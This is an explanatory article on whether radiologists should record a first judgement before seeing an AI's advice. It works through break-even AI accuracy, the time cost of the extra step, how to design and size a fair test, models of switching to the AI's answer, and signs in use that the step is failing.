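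The result also depends on what the hospital counts as an error. If it counts only missed findings, judging first is better at any level of AI accuracy, because the radiologists who judged first missed fewer findings whether the AI was right or wrong. If it counts only false alarms, judging first reduces them by five points when the AI is wrong and increases them by two when it is right, so the break-even AI accuracy is 71%.

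### Why the break-even figure is only an illustration

Fogliato and colleagues rounded their figures to whole percentages. Rounding alone could put the break-even accuracy anywhere from 50% (if W and C were both 3) to 83% (if W were 5 and C were 1).

The small number of radiologists adds much more uncertainty. The standard error is about 4.5 points for W and 1.4 points for C. If both true values were one standard error more favourable to judging first, the break-even AI accuracy would be about 93%. If both were one standard error less favourable, judging first would slightly reduce accuracy even when the AI was wrong, so it would not be worthwhile at any level of AI accuracy.

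A hospital also can't measure W and C once and then update only the accuracy in the formula for each new AI, because W may change as AI improves. People may follow a better AI more readily, so those who see its advice first would accept more of its remaining errors. A first judgement could then prevent more of those errors, which would raise W. But a better AI may err mostly on scans that radiologists also find hard. First judgements on those scans would often be wrong too, which would lower W.

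The AI's accuracy also varies between kinds of scan. If it were right on only 60% of the scans where its confidence was low, judging first would raise accuracy on those scans by 0.4 points, using the values above. That would be a reason to ask for a first judgement only on those scans, provided W and C are about the same there as elsewhere.

The same calculation works for other changes that make people more or less willing to follow an AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared ways of presenting advice that was right in 75% of cases. In one condition, people followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. In another, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. The first group, which was more sceptical, therefore did 8.4 points better on wrong advice and 9.6 points worse on right advice, which gives a break-even accuracy of 47%. The AI's accuracy was well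 above that, so the sceptical group made the appropriate choice about five points less often overall. The conditions changed how often people followed the AI but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

Independent combination, in which a second person settles disagreements without seeing the AI's answer, has the opposite trade-off. *Beyond AI advice* reports that it was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It is therefore more accurate overall if the AI is right more than 53% of the time. The AIs in the ten datasets were right 77% of the time.

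### The price of the extra time

A first judgement that raises accuracy may still take too long. The time spent on each additional correct decision is the extra time per decision divided by the gain in accuracy. If the step adds 20 seconds per scan and raises accuracy by half a percentage point, a hospital gets one more correct report for every 200 scans and spends an extra 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes, to get it.

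The hospital can compare the time the first judgement takes per additional correct decision with the time other improvements take. Independent combination needs about seven extra readings for each additional correct decision. If a reading takes three minutes, that is a little over 20 minutes, less than a third of the time the first judgement takes for the same gain in this example.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured both accuracy and time. In the first experiment, 159 people prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI's recommendations, each given with a reason, averaged 0.70. The table shows the results without an on-screen timer.

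| | Average score | Seconds per alien | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 | 63 | – |
| Advice-first | 0.74 | 48 | 51% |
| Judge-first | 0.75 | 65 | 37% |

"Bad advice" here means a recommendation of a wrong or inferior medicine. Judging first took 17 seconds longer, a statistically significant difference, and the average score was 0.01 higher. At that rate, each additional point would take about 28 minutes. But the difference in score could easily be due to chance, so there may have been no gain.

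Judging first loses even more when patients are waiting, because fewer of them get treated. At these speeds, someone in the advice-first group would treat about 75 aliens an hour and score 55 points, while someone in the judge-first group would treat about 55 and score 42. The same applies to an emergency department with a long queue. In a department that will read every scan by the end of the day regardless, the only loss is the extra time.

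In a second experiment, with 316 people, Swaroop and colleagues gave each person either timers throughout or none. Without timers, people who judged first took about as long as people who saw the advice first. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster but followed bad advice more often. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, with or without timers. A hospital should therefore test both orders at its normal pace of work, because a test without time pressure could miss both the extra time that judging first takes and the reduction in over-reliance.

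### Designing a test

Before the test begins, the hospital should choose which outcome to measure and write down how it will analyse the results. In the X-ray data, judging first did better on missed findings but not on overall accuracy, so a hospital that chose its outcome afterwards could support either policy.

It should then assign the order at random. If it does this scan by scan, every radiologist works in both orders, so differences in skill and speed between radiologists don't distort the comparison. But habits may carry over from one order to the other. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people who had worked with a timer behaved much the same after it disappeared. A radiologist who has to judge first on half of her scans might likewise start doing so on the other half, and the test would then underestimate the effect of the rule. Giving each radiologist only one order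 avoids this problem but requires more radiologists.

A test can compare each person with herself and also compare different people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, planned an experiment that would allow both, in which 2,000 people would each assess eight claims under each of several arrangements. A hospital could have each radiologist work in one order for a few weeks and then switch, choosing the starting order at random. It could then use the first period to compare different radiologists without any carry-over, and both periods to compare each radiologist with herself.

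The test should also measure how the AI performs alone and how radiologists perform without it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes a meta-analysis in which people working with an AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. A test of only the two orders might therefore identify the better of two arrangements that are both worse than the AI alone. That would have happened with the dogs' X-rays, where the AI outperformed both groups. But in the first alien experiment, both groups scored higher than the AI and people without it.

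The first answers of the judge-first group may be a poor substitute for those of a separate unaided group. The judge-first radiologists know that the AI's answer is coming and may take less care, so their first answers could understate what they can do alone.

The unaided results can also help the hospital assess arrangements it has not tried. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used measured performance to predict accurately how well other ways of dividing the work would do. The best policy they found let the AI decide when it was confident and left uncertain cases to people, who also saw the AI's prediction. Showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. A hospital may not be free to let an AI decide alone, but the finding is a reason to check whether the advice helps at all on the scans that radiologists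 still read.

The hospital should report results separately for right and wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown this, and no one could have used it to calculate how the result would change with a more accurate AI.

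Much of this advice agrees with *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for companies testing software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. It recommends setting the main outcomes in advance, comparing aided with unaided readings, and randomising readers, cases and reading conditions. Radiologists who read the same scans more than once should wait at least four weeks between sessions so that they don't remember the scans.

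Radiologists in the test should also get the same feedback they get in their normal work. The paper on human learning found that explanations were associated with better joint performance when people learned whether they had been right, and with worse performance when they did not. A test that reveals the diagnosis after each scan may therefore give results that a hospital can't reproduce, since radiologists seldom learn the diagnosis so soon.

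### Getting enough wrong advice

The better the AI, the harder it is to measure W. If an AI is wrong in 7.5% of cases, someone who judges 40 cases will get wrong advice on only three, on average. A single lucky or unlucky answer then changes that person's accuracy on wrong advice by 33 percentage points.

If the true accuracies are those from the dogs' X-rays, a test needs about 2,250 decisions with wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point difference. If 7.5% of the advice is wrong, that means 30,000 decisions per group, or 750 people judging 40 cases each. Detecting the two-point difference on right advice takes only about 2,000 decisions per group. Both calculations treat every decision as independent, but one radiologist's decisions tend to resemble one another, so a real test would need more decisions.

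The hospital can add archived scans that the AI got wrong, but the average result will then favour judging first more than ordinary work would. To correct for this, the hospital has to put the separate results for right and wrong advice back into the formula, using the AI's error rate in normal use.

That correction doesn't help if the extra errors change how the radiologists behave. Someone who sees the AI fail on every second scan will soon stop trusting it, whether or not she judges the scan first. The FDA warns that including more diseased or difficult cases than usual is likely to alter readers' performance. It allows this but recommends against choosing cases by how well the software did on them.

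A hospital could follow that advice by choosing difficult scans without looking at the AI's answers. The AI will probably make more errors on these than on ordinary scans, and they will be real errors, unlike those a researcher creates by reversing a correct answer. The hospital could also include a set of ordinary scans and check that radiologists follow correct advice about as often in both sets. The order of the scans matters too, because earlier research found that early mistakes can make people distrust an AI. Swaroop and colleagues therefore made sure that their AI's first two recommendations were the best ones.

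### Why switching rates can't be compared across orders

Researchers often measure reliance by how often people change their answers after seeing advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the standard categories. When the advice is wrong and the person's first answer was right, keeping it is correct self-reliance and changing it is over-reliance. When the advice is right and the first answer was wrong, changing it is correct reliance on the AI and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. All four categories require a first answer, which people in an advice-first group do not record.

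How often a radiologist agrees with the AI doesn't show how often its advice changes her mind. Suppose she sees the advice first and agrees with it on 90 of 100 scans. If she would have agreed on 70 without seeing it, the advice changed her mind on 20 of 30 disagreements, a switching rate of 67%. If she would have agreed on 85, it changed her mind on 5 of 15, a rate of 33%. We can't tell which happened without a record of her judgements before she saw the advice.

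Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, found a way to estimate the missing rate. Their participants sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as chair, dog and truck. The researchers used answers from some trials without AI to estimate each person's ability and each picture's difficulty. These estimates give u, the probability that a person would classify a given picture correctly without help.

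Their model assumes that people who see advice still form an answer of their own. If it matches the AI's, they keep it. If it doesn't, they switch to the AI's answer with probability s. When the AI is right, a person's final answer is therefore correct with probability

u + (1 − u) × s

Suppose someone would get 60 of every 100 pictures right alone and 84 right with correct advice. The advice corrects 24 of the 40 errors she would otherwise make, so s is 0.6. A similar formula covers wrong advice. In the full model, s can vary with the AI's accuracy, its confidence in each answer and the confidence the person would have had without help.

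Tejeda and colleagues compared these estimates with switching they observed directly. In one experiment, 60 people saw the advice together with the pictures, except in the trials without AI. In the other, 75 people classified every picture before seeing the advice, so the researchers could count how often people switched. The inferred and observed patterns were similar. People switched more often when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and they followed more accurate AIs more often.

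The experiments also add to the evidence on the order of judgement and advice. Each person worked with one of three AIs, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate.

| AI | Accuracy, advice-first | Accuracy, judge-first |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 57% | 56% |
| About as accurate | 62% | 61% |
| More accurate | 68% | 65% |

Tejeda and colleagues found no evidence of a difference between the two orders for any of the three AIs. The gap is widest for the most accurate AI, as the break-even rule would predict, but with only 20 to 25 people in each group, this could easily be chance. The two orders were also tested in separate experiments with different numbers of trials.

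People used the advice well in both experiments. In the advice-first experiment, their pattern of switching was better than about 90% of the patterns they could have followed. Tejeda and colleagues point out that most people are experts at recognising everyday objects, and that participants learned the correct answer after every picture. A radiologist has a harder task and gets much less feedback, so she may be worse at judging when to switch.

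The model's main weakness for comparing orders is its assumption that people who see advice at once still form the answer they would have given alone. If the advice stops them from studying the picture properly, they form no independent answer, but the model would still count them as having formed one and abandoned it for the advice. A hospital can use the estimates to describe how its radiologists rely on the AI, but it should choose between the orders by comparing final accuracy.

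### Signs that the step is failing in use

Radiologists may take the step seriously during a test but less seriously a year later, so the hospital should keep checking how they use it.

Careless first answers are the easiest problem to miss, because the software still records an answer for every scan. In the X-ray experiment, the radiologists had to estimate the likelihood of each finding on a slider that started at 0%, and about three quarters of the estimates stayed there. Fogliato and colleagues could not tell whether the radiologists were certain that those findings were absent or had not bothered to move the slider. Software that asks for a first judgement should therefore start with no answer selected. The hospital can also check whether first answers are as accurate as unaided readings. If they are clearly worse, radiologists are probably entering something just to see the advice.

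It is also a bad sign if radiologists almost never revise their first answers, as in the X-ray experiment. This is harmless only if those answers are at least as good as the AI's.

Frequent revisions may have nothing to do with whether the AI is right, so they aren't necessarily a good sign. The hospital can check this on a sample of scans with confirmed diagnoses. Among scans where radiologists first disagreed with the AI, it can compare how often they switched to the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. In the face-matching experiment, the figures were 59% and 16%, so people were choosing fairly well. If the two figures are about equal, radiologists are revising more or less at random, and revising more often would help only if the AI were more accurate than they are.

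Radiologists may also get around the step by opening the AI in another window or asking a colleague who has already seen its answer. Their first answers would then agree with the AI more often than expected. In the earlier example with independent errors, the radiologist and the AI should agree on 70% of scans. If her first answers suddenly agree with the AI on 85%, she may have improved or she may have seen the advice. Testing her without the AI in a few sessions on archived scans would show which.

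The hospital should look at these figures for each radiologist as well as for the department, because an average can look good when some radiologists accept nearly all the advice and others accept none. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who followed a lot of bad advice in the first half of a session usually did so in the second half too.

### What low ratings mean

People who judge first often rate an AI poorly. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists who judged first gave an average of 3.1 out of 7 when asked whether the AI had made them more accurate, compared with 4.4 in the advice-first group. The averages for whether it had made them more confident were 3.0 and 4.3. The judge-first group also found the work slightly more demanding and were less willing to use the AI in their daily jobs, though several of these differences could be due to chance. Yet the two groups were almost equally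 accurate and took almost the same time.

Part of the gap may arise because only one group could see what the AI changed. A radiologist who writes her report before seeing the advice knows exactly what it changed, which is usually nothing. One who sees the advice first doesn't know what she would have written without it, so she may credit the AI with findings she would have made anyway. The two groups can therefore answer the same question differently even if the AI helped them equally.

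Low ratings do show that the step is a burden. People who resent it are more likely to rush or avoid it, which could eventually reduce accuracy. A hospital that gets low ratings should therefore first check the accuracy of its final reports. If accuracy has not fallen, the hospital can keep the first judgement and try to make the step less tiresome, for instance by interrupting radiologists only when the AI disagrees with them.
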